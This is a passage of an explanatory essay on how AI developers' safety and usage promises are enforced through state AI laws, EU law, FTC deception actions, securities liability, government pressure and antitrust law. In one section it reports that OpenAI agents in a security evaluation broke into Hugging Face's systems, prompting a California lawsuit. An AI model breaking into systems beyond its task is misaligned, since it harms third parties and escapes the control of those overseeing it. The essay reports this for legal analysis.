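California's law is the most developed of the three state laws. It requires developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to follow their own published frameworks and bars them from making materially false statements about doing so. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's maximum is also $1 million for a first violation, and $3 million for later ones. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes Illinois's audit requirement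 as the first of its kind in a state law.

SB 53 makes the promises in a developer's framework enforceable, but the developer can weaken them if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The developer also chooses which promises to include. Anthropic responded to the law with a separate *Frontier Compliance Framework* and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. The promise to pause that it dropped in February 2026 was in the voluntary policy.

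When a developer releases a frontier model, the law requires it to publish any "generally applicable" restrictions on use. It doesn't have to disclose exceptions, since those aren't generally applicable, or enforce the restrictions it publishes. The law defines catastrophic risk as a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Tracking one man or a million people would not count. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so an operation under an "all lawful uses" clause would almost always fall outside it.

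The penalties are small compared with the contracts at stake. A $1 million fine is 0.5% of a $200 million agreement. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models much more, up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.5 billion. But although developers must document a usage policy, they don't have to make it strict.

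European law offers more protection because it regulates customers directly. The AI Act bans some uses outright, including building facial recognition databases by scraping photographs indiscriminately from the internet. The face-search site that the recruiter's agent visited might well be illegal there. If an investigation firm tracks a man unlawfully, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets him complain to a regulator and claim compensation from the firm. He has these rights whatever Anthropic's policy contains and whether or not Anthropic finds out about the tracking. Neither protection helps much against an army, because the AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

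### When a promise becomes a liability

A developer can also create a legal duty by advertising a promise, even if no AI law covers the promise. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, which are those likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices.

The FTC has used this power on privacy policies for over 20 years. In 2004, it acted against Gateway Learning, an educational company that had promised not to share customers' information, changed its policy, and then rented out information it had collected under the old one. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. Instead it obtains an order, and violating that order can lead to large fines. Facebook accepted an order in 2012 over its privacy promises and paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking it.

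Suppose a developer advertises that no customer may use its model for mass surveillance, then secretly signs a contract that permits it. Someone who subscribed because of the advertisement has a good argument that the developer misled them. The wave of ChatGPT uninstalls after OpenAI announced its Pentagon agreement suggests that some ordinary users care what armies do with a model, which would count against a developer that claimed they don't.

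Consumer-protection law mainly punishes a company for misleading people, so it generally doesn't hold a developer to a promise if the developer announces the change first. Google was able to replace its pledge on weapons by publishing new principles. The law also gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise vaguer promises. A salesperson might one day make an exception to "We do not permit mass surveillance," so publishing that is riskier than publishing "We take surveillance concerns seriously," which carries almost no risk.

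In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation of possible consumer-protection violations. The agency asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Axios reported that the FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could be costly and force it to change how it designs its models.

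Through the inquiry, the FTC is comparing what developers publish about their safeguards with what they do. Unlike METR, which can only ask for documents, the FTC can go to court to get them. The inquiry doesn't establish that either company misled its customers, because an agency can issue subpoenas without accusing anyone.

Anthropic's plan to sell shares will add another kind of liability. Investors can sue over a material falsehood in a company's filing for a public offering without proving that the company meant to deceive them. If Anthropic's filing described its red lines as absolute while a contract already waived one, such as a ban on surveillance, buyers whose shares lost value could have a claim. Any damages would compensate those buyers for their losses, not the people under surveillance.

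### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, the day the company announced its embedded assessors. According to the *Los Angeles Times*' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI had called the incident a "warning shot".

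OpenAI was running the agents itself, so no customer broke a usage policy. The case is still relevant because its central allegation doesn't depend on any promise. If a court accepts that a developer must guard against what its agents will foreseeably do, the developer can't escape that duty by rewriting a document. The terms that make users responsible for an agent's actions wouldn't protect OpenAI either, because Hugging Face's losses and the state's claims don't arise under OpenAI's contracts with users.

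Extending the argument to customers would be difficult. When an investigation firm tells an agent to track someone, the firm's own decision comes between the developer's safeguards and the harm, and courts are often reluctant to hold a supplier responsible for a buyer's deliberate wrong. But a developer whose policy prohibits covert tracking can hardly deny that it foresaw this use. A lawyer could use the policy as evidence against the developer, which gives companies worried about liability another reason to write shorter policies.

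The case is less than three weeks old and may take years. OpenAI could also settle it, leaving no ruling for anyone else to rely on.

### A government on both sides

The federal government now asks developers for safety promises, investigates whether they have kept their promises to consumers, and buys their products on terms that remove some of their restrictions. When one company refused to remove its last two restrictions, the government punished it with supply chain designations. An official who wants a restriction removed has many ways to pressure a developer that keeps it.

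In June 2026, the US government moved quickly to restrict access to new AI models. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result amounts to licensing in practice.

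Officials may have good reasons to hold back a dangerous model, and a check before release could protect people whom no usage policy would. But officials can also use that power for other ends. If the withdrawn models had earned Anthropic $50 million a day (an invented figure), the 19-day withdrawal would have cost it $950 million, or 950 times California's maximum fine for one violation. A developer in a contract dispute with the Pentagon would know that it risked a similar loss, even if no official threatened one.

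Secrecy makes it harder to tell safety decisions from bargaining. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that, as of early November, the Trump administration was refusing to release information about its AI testing framework. If officials published the criteria, a court or a newspaper could at least ask whether a delayed model had failed to meet them.

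One remedy is to have promises enforced by institutions that don't want the product themselves, such as California's attorney general, the European Commission and the federal courts. But California's law excludes the federal government's lawful activity, and the EU's exempts military use. These laws therefore don't cover the two restrictions that the Pentagon most wanted Anthropic to drop. Congress could put those restrictions into law but so far has not.

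### Common red lines and antitrust law

Developers could try to resist this pressure together by signing an agreement not to sell models for mass surveillance. In the game between two developers, both earned more if both kept a restriction, but neither could count on the other to keep it. An agreement would make each developer's promise explicit, and a customer who threatened to go to a rival that had signed would find the same restriction there.

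The companies can already meet through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose six members at the end of 2024 included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its members averaged 74.4% in Wang and colleagues' scoring, against 40.7% for the other ten companies. Membership may explain little of this difference, because the members are mostly the largest developers, with the most staff to write reports.

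Competitors who agree not to serve a customer may be breaking antitrust law, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a good motive is a weak defence. In 1978, the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court said that engineers who thought competition dangerous should take that argument to Congress. In 1990, it ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had jointly refused to take new criminal cases for poor defendants until their customer, the city government, raised their pay. It did so even though higher pay might have improved the defendants' representation.

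A pact on red lines would differ from both because it would not set prices, and the companies could still compete for all the Pentagon's other work. A judge might therefore weigh its benefits against its effect on competition instead of condemning it outright. But the Pentagon could truthfully say that it wanted a lawful service and every capable American supplier had agreed not to provide it. Few company lawyers would approve an agreement whose legality was so uncertain. The public also has reason to be wary, since companies that agree to refuse a customer's request might find it easier to fix prices together.

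Developers have some safer options. Each can publish its own red line and let an auditor confirm that its contracts contain it. Rivals that can see each other's restrictions might keep them without an agreement, and the law generally allows companies to copy each other's policies as long as each decides alone. Antitrust law also largely protects companies that lobby together for a statute, even one that would restrict their own market. Amodei seems to have turned toward legislation. In September he called for companies to "pace the frontier", and in early December he published principles for AI safety legislation, which White's letter to the British committee mentions.

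The government can also authorise cooperation. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they join certain voluntary agreements that serve national defence, but the executive branch has to approve the agreement first.
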